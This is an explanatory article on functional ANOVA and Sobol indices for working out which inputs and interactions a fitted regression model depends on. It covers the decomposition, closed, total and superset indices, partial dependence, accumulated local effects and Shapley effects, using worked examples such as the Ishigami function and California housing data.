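# Functional ANOVA and Sobol indices: which inputs and interactions a fitted regression model depends on

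## What it means to ask which inputs a fitted model depends on

Functional ANOVA writes a regression model's prediction as the sum of a constant, one function for each input, and further functions for pairs and larger groups of inputs whose joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. A Sobol index is the share of the variance in the model's output that one of these functions accounts for. Engineers have long used both methods to study simulation programs. More recently, researchers have used them to explain machine-learning models, which are usually too complicated to understand by reading them.

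A typical example is a model that predicts the median house value in a California district. The standard dataset has 20,640 rows, one per district, and Inria's *The California housing dataset* lists eight numerical inputs: median income, house age, average rooms, average bedrooms, population, average occupancy, latitude and longitude. Bénard (2025), in *Tree Ensemble Explainability through the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition and TreeHFD Algorithm*, fitted a model to these data with xgboost, a program that adds up many small decision trees. A single prediction from such a model typically takes thousands of operations, so a person can learn little by reading the trees. A user may still want to know whether house age matters at all, or whether latitude and longitude matter separately or only as a pair.

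Different methods give different answers to these questions. In *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024) trained a model to predict daily bicycle rentals from 12 inputs, then ranked the inputs by two common methods. One shuffles an input's values and records how much the prediction error grows, and the other retrains the model without that input. Both put temperature, season, humidity and the number of days since the start of the data among the top six, but in different orders. Neither ranking is wrong, because the two methods measure different things. Ewald and colleagues also cite a study in which practitioners chose between such methods mostly by superficial criteria, such as the year of publication or whether the output matched what they already believed.

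### The fitted model and the function behind the data

The fitted model, f, is the function that a learning algorithm has produced, and it is fixed now that training is over. Anyone with access to f can compute its output for any inputs, including inputs that no real district has.

The fitted model f is an estimate of another function, the true regression function m. We usually assume that the outcome is Y = m(X) + noise, where X = (X1, ..., Xd) are the inputs and the noise is independent of them and averages zero. So m(x) is the average outcome among all cases with inputs x. Nobody can evaluate m directly, so the learning algorithm estimates it from a finite sample of outcomes.

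Sobol indices describe f. Ewald and colleagues point out that the indices use only the prediction function and never compare it with the actual outcomes, so even a badly fitted model has well-defined Sobol indices. How well they also describe m depends on how close f is to m, which varies widely. Among nine public datasets, Bénard reports an accuracy for xgboost of 97% on power-plant data, 83% on housing data and 20% on a nutrition dataset, where the model overfits. We could learn very little about nutrition from that last model, even if we computed its Sobol indices exactly.

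Even m does not capture everything the inputs can tell us about Y. Suppose old districts have the same average price as new ones but a much wider spread of prices. A buyer can then use house age to judge how much Y varies, but m is only an average, so a perfect regression model would not use house age.

### The probability behind the question

To illustrate the basic terms, let X1 and X2 be the numbers shown by two fair dice, and let the model be their total, f(X) = X1 + X2. The input distribution is the set of possible inputs with their probabilities, here 36 pairs with probability 1/36 each. The expectation is the average over that distribution, so E[X1] = 3.5 and E[f(X)] = 7. The variance is the average squared distance from the expectation, which is about 2.92 for one die and 5.83 for the total.

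Covariance measures whether two quantities move together. It is the average product of their differences from their expectations. X1 and the total have a covariance of 2.92, which is positive because high totals tend to come with a high first die. Dividing a covariance by the square roots of the two variances gives the correlation, which lies between −1 and 1.

Two quantities are independent if knowing one leaves the probabilities of the other unchanged, as with the two dice. Independence is a stronger condition than zero covariance. For example, X1 and (X1 − 3.5)² have zero covariance, even though X1 determines the square.

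The conditional expectation E[f(X) | X1] is the average of f over all cases that share the same value of X1. If f is the total of two dice and X1 is the first die, this average is X1 + 3.5, so it is 5.5 when the first die shows 2. The conditional expectation is also the best prediction of f from X1, because no other function g(X1) has a smaller mean squared error E[(f(X) − g(X1))²]. Before either die is seen, the best prediction of the total is 7, with a mean squared error of 5.83. Seeing the first die cuts the error to 2.92, so that die accounts for half the variance of the total, and Sobol indices are shares of variance like this one.

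The same definition works for any set S of inputs, written X_S. *Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs* (Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues, 2023) describes it as an orthogonal projection, which means that the remaining error (here X2 − 3.5) is uncorrelated with every function of the known inputs.

We don't know the exact probability distribution of the housing model's inputs, so we usually approximate it with the 20,640 rows and estimate expectations by averaging over them.

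### Use, information and cause

"Which inputs matter?" can mean at least three things.

Asking which inputs a fitted model f depends on can mean asking whether f's output changes when one input changes and the others stay fixed. It can also mean asking whether knowing an input improves the best prediction of f's output. Or it can be a question about causes in the world, such as whether house prices would change if somebody changed the input.

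When inputs are correlated, an input can carry information about a model's output even if the model doesn't use it. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this with a linear model trained on health-survey data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. The researchers deliberately left out body mass index, then scored all five quantities with Shapley values, a game-theory rule for dividing a total among players, which here are the inputs. The rule needs a value for f when only some inputs are known. The interventional version fills in the unknown inputs without regard to the known ones, and it gave body mass index a score of zero. The observational version uses the conditional expectation of f given the known inputs, and it gave body mass index some of the credit because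 body mass index is correlated with inputs that the model does use.

Both scores are correct, but they measure different things. Chen and colleagues call the interventional version "true to the model" and the observational one "true to the data", and they argue that the choice should depend on the application. For a bank's loan model, they replaced up to ten of each applicant's inputs with the average value, in the order given by each ranking. The predicted odds of default fell much further under the interventional ranking, as one would expect, since changing an input that f does not use leaves the prediction unchanged. For a biological example, they took measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 of those genes plus noise. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40. The fitted model was a lasso, a linear regression that tends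 to keep only a few inputs out of a correlated group, and it can keep the wrong ones. The observational score also gives credit to inputs correlated with the ones the lasso kept, so it can recover some of the genes the lasso missed.

That second result is weaker evidence about causes than it may seem. The simulation computed the response directly as a sum of measured genes, and no unmeasured variable affected both the genes and the response. Researchers can rarely be sure of this with real data.

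*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice a source of controversy, and it puts several authors in the opposite camp from the one Chen and colleagues put them in.

A model can also use an input that carries no information about the outcome by itself. Ewald and colleagues give the example of two independent coin flips and an outcome that is 1 when exactly one of them is heads. A model that reproduces this outcome uses both flips, which together determine it, but knowing only one flip leaves the odds at fifty-fifty. Questions about information therefore have to cover groups of inputs as well as single ones. Ewald and colleagues also describe an outcome equal to X1, with X2 a slightly noisy copy of X1. X2 predicts the outcome very well on its own but adds nothing once X1 is known.

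f alone cannot reveal what causes Y. *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* (2024), drawing on work by Zhao and Hastie, describes when f can help estimate a causal effect. We set one input to a chosen value, average f over the other inputs, and repeat for other values. The resulting curve estimates the causal effect of that input on Y if the other inputs satisfy the back-door criterion. Roughly, this means that they account for every common cause of the input and the outcome, and that none of them is a consequence of the input. Querying f cannot show whether this condition holds. The housing data probably fail it for median income, because well-paid jobs nearby raise both incomes and prices, and jobs are not among the eight inputs.

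Functional ANOVA and Sobol indices describe use and information relative to a stated input distribution. Suppose someone applies the California model only to districts in San Francisco. The function is the same, but latitude and longitude now barely vary, so they can account for much less of the variation in its output than they do across the state. An importance score is therefore incomplete without the input distribution used to compute it.

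The distribution can even determine whether an input counts as used. Ewald and colleagues consider the model f = x1 − x2 on data where X2 is an exact copy of X1. The formula contains both inputs, but the output is zero for every real case. Shuffling x1 raises the mean squared error from 1 to 3, so x1 would count as important in a shuffling test, but only because shuffling creates input pairs that never occur. Exact copies are rare, but weaker dependence causes a milder form of the problem, and according to Il Idrissi and colleagues, the large majority of practical applications have dependent inputs. For example, districts with many rooms per house also have many bedrooms.

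When the inputs are independent, an input that f does not use adds no information about the output, either alone or alongside other inputs. This is not guaranteed when the inputs are dependent, and *Generalized Sobol sensitivity indices for dependent variables* (2013) warns that the ordinary Sobol indices then carry redundant information and can mislead.

### Where the method comes from

The name ANOVA, short for analysis of variance, comes from agricultural statistics. *Sobol' Indices* (Owen, 2016) begins its history of ANOVA with a 1923 study of potato varieties and fertilizers by Fisher and MacKenzie, and illustrates the method with made-up yields. The average plot yields 123.0 kg. The best fertilizer adds 19.4 kg on average and the best variety adds 13.3 kg, so a plot with both would yield 155.7 kg if the two effects simply added. It actually yields 145.0 kg, and the 10.7 kg difference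 is an interaction between fertilizer and variety. Functional ANOVA applies the same decomposition to a function instead of a table.

Most papers credit the general decomposition to Wassily Hoeffding in 1948. His paper from that year, *A Class of Statistics with Asymptotically Normal Distribution*, studied U-statistics, which average a function over all selections of a few observations from a sample, and worked out their variance. However, Fisher and van Zwet's memoir, *Wassily Hoeffding*, places the decomposition of an arbitrary function in an unpublished paper of 1961. The Russian mathematician Ilya Sobol' reached the same decomposition in 1969 through work on numerical integration. His 1990 paper, *On sensitivity estimation for nonlinear mathematical models*, added a way to estimate by random sampling how sensitive a function is to any group of its inputs. In *Global sensitivity indices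 for nonlinear mathematical models and their Monte Carlo estimates* (2001), he called the indices "more or less evident" and the algorithm the real breakthrough, since it needs only values of f. This made it useful for simulation programs, such as those for aircraft wings or climate projections, where there is code to run but usually no formula to analyse.

All of this work assumed independent inputs. Charles Stone in 1994 and Giles Hooker in 2007 extended the decomposition to dependent ones. Hooker was concerned with machine learning, where a learned function can extrapolate badly in regions with little data, and the usual diagnostics give those regions too much weight. *High Dimensional Model Representation as a Glass Box in Supervised Machine Learning* (Bastian and Rabitz, 2018) uses the decomposition under the name common among chemists and engineers. *Common Functional Decompositions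 Can Mis-attribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations* (2025) lists functional ANOVA among the standard ways to decompose a learned function.

### A small example

A function small enough to check by hand is

f(x) = x1 + x1·x2,

with three inputs, each following the standard normal distribution (the bell curve with expectation 0 and variance 1). The third input does not appear in the formula. One version of the example makes the three inputs independent, and a harder version gives every pair a correlation of 0.5.

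The effect of x2 depends on x1. When x1 is 2, raising x2 by one raises the output by 2; when x1 is −2, the same change lowers it by 2; when x1 is 0, it does nothing. So f uses x1 and x2 but not x3, under either distribution. Whether x3 carries information about the output does depend on the distribution. If the inputs are independent, x3 doesn't help predict the output. With correlation 0.5, the best guess for x1 is half of x3, so knowing only x3 allows a better prediction of f than knowing none of the inputs. We can't draw conclusions about causes from this example, because it has only a formula and no outcome Y.

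## Splitting a function into main effects and interactions when inputs are independent

The running example, f = x1 + x1·x2, can be split into a main effect and an interaction in more than one way. We could take x1 as the main effect and x1·x2 as the interaction, or we could write f as 2x1 + (x1·x2 − x1), which doubles the main effect and changes the interaction. Gevaert and Saeys (2024), in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, similarly rewrite x1 + x2·x3. They also describe a "trivial decomposition", which puts all of f into the component for the full set of inputs and makes every other component zero. All these decompositions add up to the original function, so we need a rule for choosing one before we can say what the main effect of x1 is.

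Functional ANOVA explains as much of f as possible with a constant, then as much of the remainder as possible with functions of one input, then with functions of two inputs, and so on. The best prediction of f from a set of inputs is its conditional expectation given those inputs, so the components are built from conditional expectations. The construction below assumes that the inputs are independent and that f(X) has finite variance.

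### Building the components one order at a time

The constant is the mean output, written f_∅ because it depends on the empty set of inputs:

f_∅ = E[f(X)].

The main effect of input i is the amount by which the average output differs from the mean once we know that input:

f_i(x_i) = E[f(X) | X_i = x_i] − f_∅.

For a pair, we take the average output given both inputs and subtract everything that the constant and the two main effects already explain:

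f_ij(x_i, x_j) = E[f(X) | X_i = x_i, X_j = x_j] − f_i(x_i) − f_j(x_j) − f_∅.

Larger sets follow the same pattern. For any set S of inputs,

f_S(x_S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S] − (the sum of f_T(x_T) over all strict subsets T of S).

Independence makes these conditional expectations simple to compute. We fix the inputs in S at the chosen values and average f over the other inputs, whose distribution is the same whatever values we choose.

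The last set contains every input. Once we know all the inputs, there is nothing left to average, so the conditional expectation is f itself and the last component is f minus all the other components. The components therefore add up to f. There is one component for each subset of the inputs, or 2^d in total. A model with the eight housing inputs has 256 components: a constant, 8 main effects, 28 pairwise interactions and 219 interactions among three or more inputs.

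*Additive Decomposition*, a set of teaching slides from SLDS at LMU Munich, uses the function f = 2 + x1² − x2² + x1·x2, where both inputs are whole numbers from −10 to 10. If all 21 values are equally likely, the average of a squared input is 36.67. The two squares cancel on average and the product averages zero, so the constant is 2. Averaging f over x2 and subtracting the constant gives the main effect f_1 = x1² − 36.67. Doing the same over x1 gives f_2 = 36.67 − x2². The remainder, x1·x2, is the interaction f_12. At x1 = 5 and x2 = 10, the output is −23, which is the sum of 2 from the constant, −11.67 from x1, −63.33 from x2 and 50 from the interaction.

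### A formula without the recursion

We can also write each component directly in terms of conditional expectations. Substituting the formulas for the main effects into the one for a pair gives

f_12 = E[f | X1, X2] − E[f | X1] − E[f | X2] + E[f].

For three inputs, the same substitution gives a plus sign for the full triple, minus signs for the three pairs, plus signs for the three single inputs and a minus sign for the mean. The general version is the Möbius formula:

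f_S = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · E[f | X_T], summed over all subsets T of S,

where |S| is the number of inputs in S.

The Möbius formula follows from the recursion, which is equivalent to E[f | X_T] being the sum of the components for all subsets of T, including T itself. When we substitute that sum into the formula, each component f_R appears once for every set T that contains R and lies within S. If S has k inputs that R lacks, we get these sets by adding none, some or all of the k inputs to R. When k is at least 1, there are as many ways to add an even number of inputs as an odd number, so the plus and minus signs cancel. This leaves only f_S, for which k = 0.

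*Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) credits this formula to Hoeffding's 1948 paper. However, *On decompositions of multivariate functions* (Kuo, Sloan and colleagues, 2010) presents an explicit formula for the components as new, even for functional ANOVA.

### Why there is only one such decomposition

Every component except the constant averages to zero over any one of its inputs, whatever the values of its other inputs. To prove this, choose an input i in S and pair each term E[f | X_T] of the Möbius formula in which T lacks i with the term E[f | X_T, X_i]. The two terms have opposite signs because their sets differ by one input. Averaging over X_i leaves the first term unchanged, because it does not involve X_i. The second term is already an average over every input outside T except i, so averaging over X_i as well turns it into E[f | X_T]. The terms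 in each pair therefore cancel.

This proof needs independence when we average over X_i, because we use the same distribution for X_i whatever values the other inputs take. If x1 and x2 were correlated, the distribution of x2 would depend on x1, and the pairs of terms would not generally cancel.

It follows that different components are uncorrelated. If S and R are different sets, one of them, say S, contains an input i that the other lacks. When every input except X_i is fixed, f_R is constant and f_S averages to zero over X_i, so their product also averages to zero. This holds for all values of the fixed inputs, so E[f_S·f_R] = 0. Independence matters here too, because X_i must keep its usual distribution after we fix the others.

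The components are uncorrelated, but they can still depend on each other. For example, if x1 and x2 are independent with mean zero, then x1 and x1·x2 are uncorrelated, but the product must be 0 whenever x1 is 0. The slides from LMU Munich therefore go too far in describing the components as mutually independent.

No other decomposition has components that average to zero in this way. Suppose components g_S also sum to f and have the same property. If we fix the inputs in S and average f over all the others, any g_R that involves an input outside S averages to zero, because the inputs are independent, and any g_R that involves only inputs in S is unchanged. So E[f | X_S] is the sum of g_R over all subsets R of S. When S is empty, this gives g_∅ = E[f]. When S contains only input i, it gives g_i = E[f | X_i] − g_∅, which is the main effect defined above. Continuing to pairs and larger sets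 gives the same recursion that defines f_S, so g_S and f_S are equal, except possibly on a set of input values with probability zero.

We can test a proposed split by checking that its interaction averages to zero over each of its inputs. For example, if x2 has mean zero, averaging the interaction in 2x1 + (x1·x2 − x1) over x2 leaves −x1, so this split fails.

Because the components are uncorrelated, their variances add up to the variance of f, so Sobol indices can be shares of that total. The constant plus the main effects is also the best approximation of f by a sum of one-input functions, as measured by mean squared error. The remainder is uncorrelated with every function of a single input, so changing the one-input functions cannot reduce the error. Bastian and Rabitz list a similar property for dependent inputs, where the components explain as much variance as possible among all those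 that satisfy hierarchical orthogonality, a weaker condition than being uncorrelated.

### The running example and its input distribution

In the running example with independent standard normal inputs, the mean of x1 is 0. The mean of x1·x2 is the product of the two means, which is also 0, so the constant is 0. If we fix x1 and average over x2, the product disappears and x1 remains, so f_1 = x1. If we fix x2 and average over x1, both terms disappear, so f_2 = 0. Subtracting these from f leaves f_12 = x1·x2. Knowing x3 changes none of these averages, so every component that contains x3 is zero, and f_1 and f_12 are the only non-zero components of the eight.

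The main effect of x2 is zero even though the model uses x2, because its positive and negative effects on the output cancel on average.

Now suppose that x2 has mean 1 instead of 0, and nothing else changes. If we fix x1 and average over x2, we get x1 + x1·1, so the main effect of x1 is now 2x1. The interaction becomes x1·(x2 − 1). The model is the same as before, but part of the product has moved into the main effect of x1, because x1 now has an average slope of 2. The split changes again for other means:

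| Mean of x1 | Mean of x2 | Constant | f_1 | f_2 | f_12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | x1 | 0 | x1·x2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2x1 | 0 | x1·(x2 − 1) |
| 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | x1·(x2 + 1) |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | x1 − 1 | x2 | (x1 − 1)·x2 |

When x2 is centred on −1, x1 has no main effect, although it appears in both terms of the formula. When x1 is centred on 1, x2 gains a main effect.

Relabelling an input's scale does not change the split. If we record a temperature in kelvins instead of degrees Celsius and rewrite the formula to match, each district or patient still has the same main effects and interactions, because the conditional expectations are the same. In an ordinary regression with a product term, by contrast, the coefficient of x1 is its slope when x2 equals zero, so it depends on the zero point of the x2 scale.

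Potts and Weidensager (2024), in *ANOVA-Boosting for Random Fourier Features*, give an example in which the inputs keep the same means but the shape of their distribution changes. Their function is a product, f = g1(x1)·g2(x2), with

g1(x1) = |x1| / (1 + x1²)² and g2(x2) = max(1 − |x2|, 0).

When the inputs are independent and g1 and g2 have averages a1 and a2, the product g1·g2 has constant a1·a2, main effects (g1 − a1)·a2 and (g2 − a2)·a1, and interaction (g1 − a1)·(g2 − a2). The input distributions affect these terms only through a1 and a2. When both inputs are uniform between −1 and 1, a1 is 0.25 and a2 is 0.5, so the constant is 0.125. When both are standard normal, a1 is 0.2148 and a2 is 0.3687, so the constant is 0.0792.

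At the point where both inputs are zero, g1 is 0 and so is the output. Under the uniform distribution, this zero is the sum of 0.125 from the constant, −0.125 from x1, 0.125 from x2 and −0.125 from the interaction. Under the normal distribution, the same four terms are 0.079, −0.079, 0.136 and −0.136. Changing the distribution only shifts and rescales the main effects in this example, because the function is a product. Potts and Weidensager note that the distribution can matter much more for more complicated functions.

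### Fixing inputs instead of averaging over them

The Möbius formula still works if we replace the conditional expectations with another rule for removing inputs. The rule must turn f into a function of the remaining inputs only, and leave f unchanged when we remove nothing. Gevaert and Saeys prove that every additive decomposition comes from some rule of this kind. For the trivial decomposition, the rule replaces f with zero whenever we remove at least one input. Functional ANOVA removes inputs by averaging over them.

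A third option is to fix the removed inputs at one chosen point c, the anchor. This gives the anchored decomposition, which *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement* (2019) traces back at least to Sobol' in 1969. Its constant is f(c), and the main effect of input i is the change in the output when we move only that input away from the anchor. Computing the interaction of two inputs at a given point takes four evaluations of f: one with both inputs moved, two with only one of them moved, and one at the anchor.

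For the running example with the anchor at zero, the result is the same as in functional ANOVA, x1 plus x1·x2. This agreement depends on the choice of anchor. If we put the anchor at x1 = 1 and x2 = 1 and keep the standard normal inputs, the constant is 2, the main effects are 2x1 − 2 and x2 − 1, and the interaction is (x1 − 1)·(x2 − 1). These terms still add up to f, but the interaction is correlated with both main effects. The main effect of x1 has a variance of 4, although the variance of f is only 2, so we can't read these variances as shares of a total.

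The choice of anchor also matters if we drop the interaction to get a simpler model. With the anchor at (1, 1), the constant and main effects add up to 2x1 + x2 − 1, which has a mean squared error of 4. The functional ANOVA version is x1, with an error of 1. Predicting zero everywhere has an error of 2, so the anchored approximation is worse than using no inputs. Gao and Hesthaven (2010), in *On ANOVA expansions and strategies for choosing the anchor point*, explain that the anchored version avoids computationally demanding high-dimensional integrals, but its accuracy is sensitive to the choice of anchor.

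Still, neither averaging nor anchoring introduces unnecessary interactions. Kuo and colleagues prove this for a family of decompositions that includes both. If f can be written as a sum in which no term involves all the inputs in a given set, then the components for that set and for every larger set containing it are zero. Both methods therefore find no three-way interaction in x1 + x2·x3, even though the function can also be written as 2x1 + (x2·x3 − x1), where the second term depends on all three inputs.

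### Partial dependence and accumulated local effects

Many people who explain machine-learning models already know main effects as partial dependence plots, which Friedman introduced in 2001. Each plot shows the model's average prediction when one input is set to the same value in every row of data, for a range of values of that input. This is the curve described earlier in connection with causal effects.

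When the inputs are independent, the partial dependence curve for X_i estimates E[f | X_i], so the main effect is the partial dependence minus the mean of f. A partial dependence plot for two inputs contains both of their main effects, so we have to subtract those to get the interaction. The *mlr Tutorial* (2016), for a machine-learning package in R, describes a function that does this for every pair. *PDD-SHAP* (2022) uses the name "partial dependence decomposition" for functional ANOVA with general input distributions, but the plots themselves do not add up to the model. In the running example, the curve for x1 is x1 and the surface for x1 and x2 is x1 + x1·x2, so adding them would count x1 twice.

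Apley (2016) proposed accumulated local effects (ALE) in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* because partial dependence can require predictions for combinations of inputs that never occur. To compute the ALE curve for x1, we take the cases whose x1 is close to each value z, compute how fast f changes with x1 in each case, and average these slopes. We then add up the average slopes from the lowest value of x1 to the value of interest, and shift the curve so its mean is zero. Tree models have jumps instead of slopes, so in practice we use differences in f across small intervals.

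In the running example, the slope with respect to x1 is 1 + x2. With independent standard normal inputs, this slope averages 1 at every value of x1, and integrating that average over x1 gives x1, the same main effect as before. This agreement holds for any smooth function of independent inputs, because independence makes the average of the slopes equal to the slope of the average.

Slopes can also reveal interactions. Heiß, Herbinger and colleagues (2026) point out in *SAILS* that the slope with respect to one input depends only on the components that contain that input, since the others stay constant as it changes. Their example is f = x1³ + x2 + 0.5·x1·x2, whose slope with respect to x1 is 3x1² + 0.5·x2. If we hold x1 fixed, the slope still varies with x2 because the two inputs interact.

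Partial dependence and ALE can give different main effects when the inputs are correlated. Apley takes f = x1·x2 with two standard normal inputs whose correlation is ρ. The partial dependence of x1 is zero. For ALE, the average slope at x1 is ρ·x1, which integrates to a main effect of ρ(x1² − 1)/2. (The 2016 paper prints ρ(x1² − 1), but its own definition gives the factor of one half.) Apley argues that the ALE effect may be more informative when ρ is large and positive, because raising x1 then tends to raise the output when x1 is positive and lower it when x1 is negative. But Apley calls the debate "largely academic", since nobody should interpret main effects on their own when there is a strong interaction.

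ALE also has components for pairs and larger groups of inputs, and all the components add up to f when combined with the mean. The components can be correlated, but they have a weaker property that *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (2024) calls pseudo-orthogonality. Applying the ALE procedure to a single component returns that component for its own set of inputs and zero for every other set. Apley could not find a usual notion of orthogonality that fits this property.

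ALE is faster to compute than partial dependence. To plot two inputs, ALE evaluates f four times per row of data, however fine the grid is, while partial dependence evaluates f once per row for every grid point. Apley compared them on a boosted-tree model of income trained on census data from 30,162 people. The ALE plot for age and weekly working hours took about 15 seconds on a laptop with 50 intervals per input, and the partial dependence plot took about 35 minutes with only 20 grid values per input. The two plots looked nearly identical.

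An interaction is easy to misread without the main effects, whichever method produced it. That census model predicted the log-odds of earning more than $50,000 a year. For 75-year-olds, the interaction component fell by 0.5 as working hours rose from 35 to 80 a week, but the main effect of hours rose by more, and the two add up to an increase of about 0.6. Longer hours therefore raised their predicted chance of a high income, though by less than for 25-year-olds.

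## Sobol indices as shares of variance

With independent inputs, which we still assume here, a short calculation turns the components into Sobol indices.

### The variance identity

The variance of f is the average of (f − f_∅)², and f − f_∅ is the sum of all the components except the constant. Squaring this sum gives the square of every component, plus twice the product of every pair of different components. The products average zero because the components are uncorrelated and have mean zero. The square of f_S averages to Var(f_S), again because its mean is zero. So

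Var(f) = Σ Var(f_S), summed over all non-empty sets S.

The Sobol index of S is one term of this sum divided by the total:

S_S = Var(f_S) / Var(f).

The indices are never negative, and they add up to 1. The index of a single input, S_i, is called its first-order index, and the index of two or more inputs, such as S_12, is called an interaction index.

In the running example, f = x1 + x1·x2, the main effect x1 has variance 1. The interaction x1·x2 has mean zero, so its variance is the average of x1²·x2², which is 1 × 1 = 1. The variance of f is therefore 2, so S_1 and S_12 are both 0.5 and every other index is zero.

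*A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (Francom and Nachtsheim, 2025) computes these shares for an engineering model that predicts the stress in a material from ten uncertain parameters. Parameter 6 accounted for about 70% of the variance by itself, parameter 3 for 10% and parameter 7 for 5%. The interaction of parameters 3 and 6 added 6%, and that of parameters 6 and 7 added 3%. These five functions account for about 94% of the variance, and the other 1,018 functions account for the remaining 6%.

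We can also use the indices to calculate the error from simplifying a model. Sobol′ shows that if we keep only the components up to some order, the mean squared error, as a share of the variance, is 1 minus the sum of their indices.

A Sobol index is a share of variance, so it has no units and doesn't show how much the output varies. Two house-price models can have identical Sobol indices even if one model's predictions vary by a few thousand dollars and the other's by hundreds of thousands. Owen uses the index's numerator, Var(f_S), to get an answer in the output's own units. Its square root is a standard deviation, which is in dollars for these models.

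### Closed, total and superset indices

A model with eight inputs has 255 Sobol indices. Analysts rarely report them all, and usually add them into sums that are more useful in practice.

The closed index of a set S is the share of variance explained by the best prediction of f from those inputs:

closed index of S = Var(E[f | X_S]) / Var(f).

The conditional expectation is the sum of the components for all subsets of S, so the closed index is the sum of their Sobol indices. For inputs 1 and 2, it is S_1 + S_2 + S_12. The closed index is also the R² of a regression of f on X_S, if the regression can use any function of those inputs. In the running example, the closed index is 0.5 for x1, 0 for x2 and 1 for the two together.

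The total index of input i, written T_i, is the sum of all the indices whose set contains i. It counts the main effect and every interaction in full. We can also write it as

T_i = E[Var(f | all inputs except i)] / Var(f).

To see why the two versions agree, suppose we know every input except i. We then know the value of every component that does not involve i, and the sum of these components is the best prediction of f. The prediction error is the sum of the components that involve i, so the mean squared error is the sum of their variances. T_i is therefore the share of variance that remains, on average, when we know every input except i.

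If we know x2 and x3 in the running example, f is x1 times the known number 1 + x2. Its remaining variance is (1 + x2)², which averages 2, and dividing by the variance of f, also 2, gives T_1 = 1. If we know x1 and x3, the remaining variance is x1², which averages 1, so T_2 = 0.5. If we know x1 and x2, no variance remains, so T_3 = 0.

Owen reports total indices for a simplified flood model with eight inputs and several outputs. The height of the dyke has an index of 0 for the height of the river, 0.28 for how far the water overflows and 0.17 for the total cost. An input's importance therefore depends on the output. The length of the river stretch has an index below one in a million for all three outputs, partly because its assumed range is only 4,990 to 5,010 metres.

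The superset index of a pair is the sum of the indices of all sets that contain both inputs. It is the share of variance we would lose by deleting the pair's interaction and every larger interaction that includes it. Sobol′ gives the example of a product of eight one-input functions, where the first two vary much more than the rest. The interaction index S_12 is 0.110, and the larger interactions that contain inputs 1 and 2 bring the superset index to 0.124.

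Kuhlmann de Canaviri and Kuhnt (2025), in *Plots for XAI*, computed superset indices for a random forest (an average of many decision trees) fitted to the California housing data. Latitude and longitude had the strongest interaction, as expected for house prices. However, these indices assume that the two coordinates are independent, and independent coordinates would place some districts in the Pacific Ocean.

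### Inputs with a first-order index of zero

In the running example, x2 has a first-order index of 0 and a total index of 0.5. Knowing x2 alone does not improve the best prediction of f, which stays at zero. But if we already know x1, learning x2 removes all the remaining error, which is half the variance of the output. An analyst who dropped every input with S_i = 0 would drop x2 along with x3, which the model doesn't use.

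The same thing happens in the Ishigami function, a standard test case for these methods:

f = sin(x1) + 7·sin²(x2) + 0.1·x3⁴·sin(x1),

where all three inputs are uniform between −π and π. If we fix x3 and average over x1, the sine averages zero, so x3 has no main effect. Its interaction with x1 has a variance of about 3.4, though, out of a total of 13.8. The total index of x3 is therefore 0.24.

Sobol′ warns against ranking inputs by their first-order indices when these sum to much less than 1. He gives the example of two chemical elements that have little effect separately, although compounds containing both have a large effect.

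The total indices add up to at least 1, because they count each interaction once for every input in it. Their sum, which Owen calls the mean dimension, is the average order of the components, weighted by each component's share of variance. For the running example it is 1.5, since half the variance is of order 1 and half is of order 2. Owen also gives an estimate of about 1.005 for a function of 500 inputs. Every interaction adds at least its own share of variance to the excess over 1, so that function's interactions together hold at most about 0.5% of the variance, which would be impossible to check by computing all 2^500 components.

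### Dividing interactions equally: Shapley effects

When a model has interactions, its first-order indices add up to less than 1 and its total indices to more than 1. In *Shapley effects for global sensitivity analysis*, Song, Nelson and Staum note that analysts often report both because neither deals adequately with interactions. In 2014 Owen proposed using Shapley values to give each input one number, with the numbers adding up to 1.

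An input's Shapley effect is the average amount by which learning it raises the closed index of the inputs we know, taken over all possible orders of learning the inputs one at a time. Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that only this averaging rule meets four conditions, which Owen and Prieur (2016) list in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*. The effects must add up to the total. Two inputs that add the same amount to every group must get equal effects, and an input that never adds anything must get zero. If we add together two games, each of which assigns a value to every group of inputs, each input's effects must add too.

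For independent inputs, the rule divides each interaction's variance equally among its inputs:

Shapley effect of i = Σ S_S / |S|, summed over all sets S that contain i.

This is because a component f_S counts towards the closed index only once we have learned all the inputs in S. In a random order, each of these inputs is equally likely to be the last of them to be learned, so each gets credit for f_S in the same fraction of orders.

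In the running example, x1 has a Shapley effect of 0.75, which is its own 0.5 plus half of the interaction's 0.5. The other half gives x2 an effect of 0.25, and x3 has an effect of 0.

A Shapley effect always lies between S_i and T_i, because it counts the main effect in full and only part of each interaction. *Fairness Analysis with Shapley-Owen Effects* (2024) gives a tighter upper limit, the midpoint of S_i and T_i, which it credits to Plischke and colleagues. This limit holds because an input's share of an interaction is never more than half, and it is exactly half when the interaction has only two inputs. The running example and the Ishigami function have only two-input interactions, so their Shapley effects are exactly at the midpoint.

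The choice of index can change the ranking of the inputs, as it does for the Ishigami function:

| Input | First-order index | Shapley effect | Total index |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.314 | 0.436 | 0.558 |
| x2 | 0.442 | 0.442 | 0.442 |
| x3 | 0 | 0.122 | 0.244 |
| Sum | 0.756 | 1 | 1.244 |

Input x1 is the most important by total index, but x2 is the most important by the other two measures. Both rankings are correct. If we could learn only one input, x2 would improve the prediction most, but if we had to do without one, lacking x1 would worsen the prediction most.

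Owen considers the Shapley effect a more reasonable way to allocate variance, but notes that Sobol indices are easier to compute and bound it. A Shapley effect also does not show whether an input acts alone or through interactions. The function √3·x1 + x2 has no interactions, yet its Shapley effects are 0.75 and 0.25, the same as in the running example. Sobol indices distinguish the two functions, since the first-order and total indices of x2 are both 0.25 in the additive function but 0 and 0.5 in the running example.

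### SHAP values for single predictions

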